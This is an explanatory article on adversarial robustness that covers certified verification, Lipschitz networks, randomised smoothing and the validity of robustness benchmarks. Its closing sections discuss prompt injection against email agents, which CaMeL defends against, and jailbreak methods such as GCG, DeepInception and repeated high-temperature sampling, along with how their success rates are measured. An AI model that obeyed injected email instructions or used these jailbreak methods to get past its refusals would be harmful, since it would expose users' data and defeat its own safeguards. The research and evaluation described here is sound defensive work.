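The simplest way to certify an input is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
s = h₁ − h₂.

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is common in image classifiers. The network answers "cat" when the score s is positive, and the input x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.3 has a score of 0.6. The table shows the ranges at each step of the network for two l-infinity budgets.

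| Quantity | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| s, from the ranges of h₁ and h₂ | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| s, true range | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

With a budget of 0.1, the score is at least 0.2, so the answer is always "cat". With a budget of 0.2, the calculated range includes negative scores, so it gives no certificate, even though the true score never falls below 0.2. The calculation subtracts the highest h₂, which occurs when x₁ is 0.8, from the lowest h₁, which occurs when x₁ is 0.4, but x₁ can't have both values at once. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

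In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by changing how networks are trained. They minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss, calculated from intervals, instead of the loss on altered inputs found by an attack. The intervals are usually much too wide, but training this way made them tight. The method achieved higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than more sophisticated methods of the time.

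### Exact verification

An exact method always determines whether an adversarial example exists, if it has enough time. For the small network with a budget of 0.2, it is enough to consider two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and s = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.

The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust on this input. α,β-CROWN combines splits into cases like these with bounds written as weighted sums of the inputs, which let terms such as x₁ cancel before the program calculates a range.

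Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce a billion. Programs can often rule out many cases together, but the general problem is NP-hard. One of the competition's tasks shows why, by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of yes-or-no variables and conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, a neuron that computes

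max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 when this condition is false and 0 when it is true. Other neurons can check that every input is 0 or 1. An input that passes all the checks exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also solve every such puzzle quickly. These puzzles are a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

### What size of network can a program check?

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four image tasks in the 2025 competition.

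| Network and images | Parameters | Cases | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. The VGG-16 cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and single-pixel changes leave far fewer possibilities to check. The result therefore does not mean that programs can certify networks of this size at the usual perturbation budgets.

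The transformers were the hardest of the four, although they have only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%. Their budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The task's designers had removed images that were easy to attack or to certify, which partly explains the many undecided cases. Transformers also use functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

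The competition also revealed incorrect proofs. In one task, all 50 cases had an adversarial example that gradient attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, reported 12 of the cases as proven robust, and another program, CORA, reported 18. On CIFAR-100, the program NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, 19 of which had known adversarial examples. For large networks, NNV can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees.

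Kaulen and colleagues also found adversarial examples that worked on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. They therefore scored the programs a second time with a tolerance of one millionth, and only under that scoring did programs lose points for the false proofs on these two tasks. They hope future competitions will require programs to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, it makes sense to attack certified inputs too, since an adversarial example within the certified budget would expose an error in the proof or the software.

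### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of K, the scores of two inputs at an l2 distance d differ by at most K × d. An input with score s therefore keeps its label under every change smaller than

|s| ÷ K.

For the earlier weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of size 0.01, K is the l2 norm of the weights, or 0.55. A photograph with a score of 0.5 is therefore safe from any l2 change smaller than 0.90. With more than two classes, the calculation gives a radius for the gap between the top score and each other score, and the guarantee uses the smallest of these radii.

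Finding the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as *LiST* notes, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. In the two-neuron network, each of the two sets of weights has a constant of √2 and ReLU has a constant of 1, so K is at most 2. Dividing the score of 0.6 by 2 gives a radius of 0.3. This radius is exact, because lowering x₂ from 0.3 to 0 brings the score to zero. In most deep networks, however, the product is far higher than the true constant. Twenty layers, each with a constant of 2, give a product of about a million, although hardly any change to an input would double in size at every layer.

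*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this waste by using orthogonal matrices, which leave all distances unchanged. Its networks combine these matrices with shifts that move values to neighbouring positions in the image. No layer can increase a distance, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and a single run provides the scores needed for a certificate. Hu and colleagues trained such networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

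Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can reduce its clean accuracy. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a network with such a limit reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained for accuracy, but 74% when trained for certified robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates without analysing the network's layers. They add random noise to many copies of an image, classify every copy and return the most common label. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each colour value. If the network gives the top class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change with an l2 norm below

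R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final label. Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so

R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

An attacker with this budget could move one colour value by 163 levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by almost 3.

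The proof considers every classifier that gives the top class to a share p of the noisy copies and finds the one that is easiest to attack. In that classifier, a flat boundary separates the top class from the rest, and the attacker moves straight towards it. A change of length d then reduces the top class's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ).

In the example, a change of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where another class can tie. Since this is the worst possible classifier, a real network does at least as well.

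The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it typically moves each colour value by more than 100 levels, so the network has to learn from noisy images. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

#### Why the guarantee is statistical

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use a cautious lower estimate from 100,000 noisy copies in the formula. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unacceptable where security is critical. But some methods without this statistical error also produced false proofs in the competition.

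Computing time is a bigger obstacle. On a graphics card of the time, one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, so the researchers certified only 500 ImageNet photographs. Using fewer copies saves time but limits the radius. If all the copies receive the same label, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about 1.5σ, and 100,000 copies raise that limit only to about 3.8σ.

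Classifying an image without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies. The classifier gives no answer when the leading labels are too close, which happened with 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this rule by making changes that leave the top class barely ahead, so that the system often gives no answer.

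### The best certified accuracies

The table gives the results of Hu and colleagues (2026) and the smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues (2019). All radii are l2 distances.

| Images | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
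| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1 | 57% | 37% |

The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on synthetic images. A network half its size scored 4.5 points lower on clean accuracy but only 0.9 points lower on certified accuracy at the largest radius. On ImageNet, larger networks have also brought little improvement in certified accuracy at the smallest radius. The new network, with 2 billion parameters, reached 41.2%, while a 2025 network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% with the help of synthetic images.

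Hu and colleagues claim the best results among Lipschitz networks, but smoothing still does better on ImageNet at a radius of 1. It reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019, compared with their 22.4%, although its guarantee is statistical and the figure comes from only 500 photographs. Later smoothing methods, which use diffusion models to remove the noise before classification, improved on that result.

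These figures cannot be compared directly with the 75% that adversarial training has reached on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, because a change within that budget can have an l2 norm four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. The certificates at 108/255 cover every l-infinity change of up to 1.9 levels, since 1.9 × √3,072 is about 105. So 55.8% of test images have a proof against changes of just under 2 levels, whereas the 75% is an upper bound on accuracy against changes of 8 levels.

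### What a certificate does not cover

The proof covers only the changes in the stated set. At the radii in the table, that set leaves out most rotations and crops. Researchers can define other sets, but the ones that programs can handle are often tiny. In a competition task about an indoor robot whose camera moves, α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 cases, but typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

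Certified accuracy, like accuracy under attack, describes only the tested inputs. An operator can avoid part of this problem by computing a certificate for each image as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most 0.3, and the altered image has a certified radius of 0.4. The original lies within that radius, so the network must give both images the same label. That label may still be wrong, since a network can be certifiably stable on an image that it misclassifies.

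#### Text has no agreed set of changes

A proof about text would need a set of rewordings that preserve the meaning, and nobody has worked out a satisfactory way to define that set. safeNLP is the competition's task on sentences. Its designers say researchers had not agreed on a common benchmark for text, and they offer theirs as a first attempt. Its sentences include requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot.

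The designers create variants of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model turns every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The proof must cover the smallest box that contains all these lists. A program has to show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. One such program, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 cases, proving 433 and finding a counterexample in each of the other 647.

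A proof of this kind establishes little about what an attacker can write. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

### Guarantees around a language model

A developer can instead restrict what the system does with the model's output. CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this for agents that read material from strangers. A language model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which specifies the tools to call, such as a calendar or an email service. Text from strangers can supply values for this program but cannot add steps to it.

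Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in the latest email. The program reads the email, extracts an address and sends the report. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the program won't do it, because it has no step for that. An attacker could still plant a false address, so CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. The policy might forbid sending files to an address found in a stranger's email unless the user approves.

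*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines the design for use in companies and contrasts it with a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to the rest of the system. If the sandbox allows email, a prompt injection can still make the agent send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL also checks the origin of the data in each call. It works without changing the language model, so companies can use it with models whose parameters they cannot see.

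The guarantee is that no tool call breaks the policy, whatever the stranger's text says. It holds even if the attacker fools the model that reads the text, but only if the policy is correct and the software enforces it without gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python, including the way errors redirect a program, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. If a step fails only when a private file contains a certain word, and the program then skips a message, the recipient can learn something about the file without being sent the file.

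Other attacks can succeed without breaching the policy. A stranger's email can make the assistant write a false summary, because summarising is part of the plan. CaMeL also does not address jailbreaks, because the user's own request determines the plan.

The separation also rules out some useful work. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the latest email requests, the steps depend on a stranger's text, which is what CaMeL is meant to prevent. A strict policy can also block harmless calls or require approval so often that the user stops reading the requests. The loss depends on the tasks and the policy, so a developer has to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

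## Is zero attack success the right target?

A target of zero assumes that every successful attack is a mistake by the network. For images, this is true only if no change within the perturbation budget alters what a picture shows. If an allowed change makes a horse look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" gives the same answer people would, but the benchmark still counts the attack as a success.

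### The predicted plateau on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues came to this problem through their scaling formulas, which they based on 238 training runs. The constant E in their formula is the loss that remains however large the network and the training set become, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic training images. For an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images, they estimated a remaining loss of 0.48. A straight line fitted to their trained networks converts loss into robust accuracy:

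robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, which is why the predicted plateau is near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

The prediction extrapolates far beyond their best network, which reached 73.71%. It also depends on the formula: a more flexible version leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. With images from one of the best existing generators, the first formula leaves a loss of 0.56, or 83.8%. All the networks were WideResNets trained in much the same way, so the plateau describes that method, not necessarily every possible classifier.

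### When people are fooled too

To find the cause of the remaining errors, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44%. If people would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody tested, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

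The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. The others showed no clear object. Removing all 727 from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

More than a quarter of the counted errors were therefore doubtful. The other 1,902 were on pictures people could still recognise, so invalid images explain only a minority of the network's failures.

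The human figure is weaker evidence than its closeness to the plateau suggests. It comes from only three raters, all from the researchers' own group, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they got only 85–89% of the clean versions right. Perhaps a third of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The share of invalid images may also differ from network to network. AutoAttack aimed its changes at one network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

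Later evidence is mixed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two images attacked at a budget of 8/255. A network classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly made the same mistakes. Two images can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

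Fort also found a simpler reason why a counted success may be invalid, which is that the attack may change the image more than the stated budget allows. He co-designed Ensemble everything everywhere, the 2024 defence that a re-evaluation reported as broken. The re-evaluation's code started each new round from the image altered in the previous round, so 20 changes of up to 8 levels each could add up to 160. Its first and senior authors acknowledged the error, so the near-zero accuracy they first reported does not apply to the stated budget. Fort reports over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence, but this figure is preliminary and he is assessing his own work.

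*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people easily notice changes of 8/255, but someone can notice that a picture of a bird has been altered and still see a bird.

Robust networks also do not necessarily see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. The average has to be about 50%, because every choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers, but the narrow range shows that people did not consistently side with any of them. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people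 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the experiment does not contradict the count of 727. It does mean that testers need to ask people whether an image is still valid, rather than infer this from a robust network's answer.

Some attacks leave images that people can still classify correctly. Zimmerli and colleagues laid a geometric mask over photographs from ten ImageNet classes and showed them to six people, who scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, so nearly all of a model's errors on such pictures are real failures.

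### Networks that ignore real changes

A network can still score 100% when the benchmark includes invalid images, because the benchmark compares each answer with the original label. If a picture of a horse has been altered to look like a dog, the correct answer is still "horse". Perfect robust accuracy would then require the network to ignore changes that people can see.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks already ignore a great deal of their input. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the network's answer has not. To produce such images, they built a network that can also run backwards. It converts a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains, uses some of them as class scores and ignores the rest when classifying. They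 combined the class scores of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

The network's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was similar to that of standard designs, and a gradient-based version of the attack worked on a standard ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the training loss, which does not encourage the network to use more features once a few are enough to predict the label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which networks kept predicting the same label with almost full confidence while the object in the picture turned into coloured noise.

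#### A certificate for the wrong answer

Those attacks could change a picture completely. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for invariance-based examples within the budgets that robust networks are supposed to withstand. For each handwritten digit, their program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One researcher also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

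| Who altered the digits | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 21% | 37% |
| Researcher | 26% | 88% |

The group then tested a network with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for digits that people now read differently.

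Adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained against attacks of that size never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also found robust networks more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones.

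These are small samples of simple images, and a budget of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image set on which networks could withstand large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. At that budget, a target of zero would clearly reward the wrong behaviour. At 8/255, the problem seems to affect a smaller share of images.

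Choosing a smaller budget solves only part of the problem. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by an l2 distance of 19, and so does random noise that people can hardly see. If the budget is below 19, the network may still fail on the noise, but if it is above 19, robustness requires the network to label the pineapple a goldfinch. To avoid this dilemma, a distance measure would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to the original than any picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, since one could use it to label each new picture by its nearest example.

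### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Even with a well-chosen budget, lowering the attack success rate may also lower ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* finds that robust networks are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no training method can avoid such a loss.

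In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to y × η plus noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of many is very informative. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average is 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is wrong about once in 700 inputs. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 shifts the average to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose two possible values are 2 apart.

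Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against this attacker, any classifier satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ p ÷ (1 − p) × clean error.

To see why, suppose p = 0.95 and there are 10,000 inputs. In 500 of them, the strong feature contradicts the label, and the weak features are usually right. A classifier with 1% clean error makes 100 mistakes. Robustness is best if all 100 are among these 500 inputs, which means the classifier wrongly follows the strong feature on 20% of them.

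The attacker reverses the weak features of all 10,000 inputs. In 9,500 of them, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the earlier 500 conflicting ones, so it again follows the strong feature 20% of the time and labels 1,900 correctly. On the other 500 inputs, the strong and weak features now all point to the wrong label. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

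| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the values in the last row. More training data cannot improve these limits, because the conflict is part of the data's distribution. But the limits depend on p, and nobody knows what value of p would describe photographs, or whether photographs divide into strong and weak features this way.

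### Do the classes overlap in real images?

The proof works because an attacked input from one class looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other. This cannot happen if the classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the measured distances between classes in four image datasets were much larger than twice the usual budgets.

Suppose every pair of images from different classes is at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move an image by up to ε, where ε < r. The altered image is then within ε of its own class and at least 2r − ε from every other class. Since 2r − ε is greater than ε, a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for such data, so the observed loss of accuracy must come from how networks learn or from their training data.

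The separation applies only to the images in the datasets, so it answers Tsipras and colleagues only for those images. A dataset may contain no picture of a dog close to a particular picture of a horse, even though someone could turn that horse into a dog within the budget. The invalid images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happens on CIFAR-10. The nearest-class rule would label the altered picture "horse", and the benchmark would count that as correct. Both results can therefore be true. Perfect robust accuracy on the dataset's labels may be possible, but it is a different goal from perfect agreement with people on every altered image.

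#### The data needed to learn robustly

Even when a robust classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn it from examples. Schmidt and others (2018), cited by Tsipras and colleagues, showed that robust learning may need more data than ordinary learning. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves an extreme version of this for a family of tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and ordinary learning achieves 100% clean accuracy, but the robust accuracy of any learning method averages less than 51% over the family.

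In these tasks, one fragile feature gives the label directly, so a learner can classify every clean input correctly with it. The robust features also determine the label, but through a rule that differs from task to task. If the rule can assign any label to any combination of 40 yes-or-no features, it has about a trillion entries, and a training set contains only a few of them.

Photographs are less arbitrary, because similar pictures usually have the same label and a network can generalise from one to another. Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 already do far better than 51%, even with ten classes instead of two. The large gains from synthetic images do fit the milder claim that robust learning needs more data.

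#### Arguments from geometry

Other arguments hold that adversarial examples are unavoidable when an input consists of thousands of numbers. Imagine images of pure noise, in which each of the 3,072 values is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier errs only on the brightest 1% of them. The values in an image add up to 1,536 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so the errors begin at a sum of about 1,573. To get an average image there, an attacker has to raise each value by

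37 ÷ 3,072 = 0.012,

or about 3 levels out of 255. This is an l2 distance of 0.67, although two such images are typically 22.6 apart. A similar limit on l2 distance holds for an error region of any shape, as long as the images fill the space evenly.

Photographs are not spread evenly through the space. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and whole pictures differ in brightness by far more than 3 levels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. A proof about evenly spread inputs therefore does not show that robust classification of photographs is impossible.

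Salvatore and colleagues make a different geometric argument, about the regions that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned over 90% confidence to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every other picture must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

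The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The search starts from noise that already varies in every direction and stops early if the network is easy to fool, so a high dimension may partly be another sign of fragility rather than its cause. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, a random image is also typically about 7 away from a region of full dimension, four times the largest l2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows. They offer a hypothesis about what robust networks would need but do not prove that such networks cannot exist.

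### Tolerating a few bad inputs

Probabilistic robustness replaces the demand that every nearby input be safe with a limit on the share that are not. For a tolerance κ, a network passes on an image x with label y if

the probability that f(x') ≠ y, for a random x' near x, is at most κ.

Probabilistic robustness allows a network to be wrong on up to a fraction κ of nearby inputs, or one in a thousand if κ is 0.001. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies the errors that no classifier can avoid where classes overlap. It proves that the upper limit on probabilistic robust accuracy is at least as high as the limit on worst-case robust accuracy, and can be much higher. If one in a million altered versions of a horse image looks like a dog, the worst-case requirement to label every version a horse conflicts with what people see. The probabilistic requirement hardly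 does, because it allows a few exceptions.

This weaker requirement suits faults that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, if the random inputs in the test resemble the faults in use. It offers little protection from anyone who can search for a bad input. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, random changes of 8/255 barely move the score, so an image with a score of 0.5 would pass the probabilistic test at any tolerance a tester could measure, even though an attacker could still change its label.

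Probabilistic robustness can be enough against attackers who can only try changes at random, but the number of attempts matters. With a tolerance of 0.001, one random attempt succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success can reach 63%.

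## When can success rates of language models be compared?

An attacker can usually try more than once. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The success rate therefore depends on how many tries the tester allows, as well as on the test requests and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of jailbreaks are unsound for this reason.

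### What the rate estimates

In most jailbreak studies, the attack success rate is the share of goals that the attacker reaches, not the share of attempts that work. A goal is a harmful request, such as asking for help with a phishing website, and it counts only once even though the attacker may make hundreds of attempts at it. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 100 requests, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, covering 25 of the requests. The success rate is 3% per attempt and 25% per goal.

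Chouldechova and colleagues treat the measured rate as an estimate of a probability, which the tester has to define by stating three things:

- the success criterion, which determines which answers count as harmful
- the distribution of goals, meaning the wider population of requests that the test requests represent
- the attacker's conditions, such as access to the model, control over its settings and number of tries.

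They then set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its probability. They illustrate the first with a medical trial. If more patients were alive after two years on a new treatment than after three years on the old one, that would not show that the new treatment was better, and adding more patients to the trial would not fix the comparison.

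### One try against 392

If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1%, this probability is 1% for one try, 39% for 50 tries and 98% for 392 tries.

Those 392 tries come from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It took 8 answers with each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG uses gradients to build a string of characters that it adds to the request. It improved this string over 500 steps, but the study generated only one answer with the final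 version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, with strings from different steps.

Part of the experiment was repeated with 49 answers at every setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed at about 20% for most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Most of the apparent advantage of certain settings therefore came from repeated tries rather than a higher success rate per try.

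Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as using a purpose-built jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The requests came from an earlier study that tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. The best jailbreak reached 0.88 on this model, and most stayed below 0.6. That study tried the unaltered requests only once, with a success rate of 0.31. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, and an attacker may not be able to set such a high temperature on a commercial service. Still, a new jailbreak should at least beat the unaltered request when both get the same number of tries.

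Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that keeps rewriting the request with DeepInception, which hides the request in a science-fiction story. On the open model Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for DeepInception, when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception got one answer. When each attack was limited to five answers, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% against 16%. The limit also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of answers may explain only part of the reversal.

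#### The best prompt or any prompt

Many attacks have variants, such as different templates for wrapping a request. A tester can report the success rate of the best single variant or count a request as broken if any variant works on it. The second method gives a higher rate when the variants break different requests, just as combining attacks does for images.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in two families of attack, other variants succeeded on requests where the best variant failed. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses that the best variant exploits would leave the model vulnerable on those requests. The paper recommends reporting how success varies across the variants and how many more requests they succeed on together than the best one does alone.

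### Why the average is not enough

The formula for repeated tries applies to a single request, and putting the average success rate of many requests into it can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one request in 100 succeeds half the time and the other 99 never succeed. The average success rate per try is 0.5%. After 15 tries, the vulnerable request has almost certainly succeeded and the others have not, so the true rate is about 1%. The formula gives

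1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁵ = 7.2%.

The formula treats all requests as equally vulnerable. When their vulnerability differs, it always overestimates the success rate for more than one try, because many of the extra tries go to requests that are hard to break or have already been broken.

This also explains how raising the temperature could increase the success rate over 49 tries while the rate for one try stayed near 20%. If one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate is 20% for any number of tries. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the rate over 49 tries is almost 100%. Llama 2 moved partway from the first pattern towards the second as the temperature rose, because fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding.

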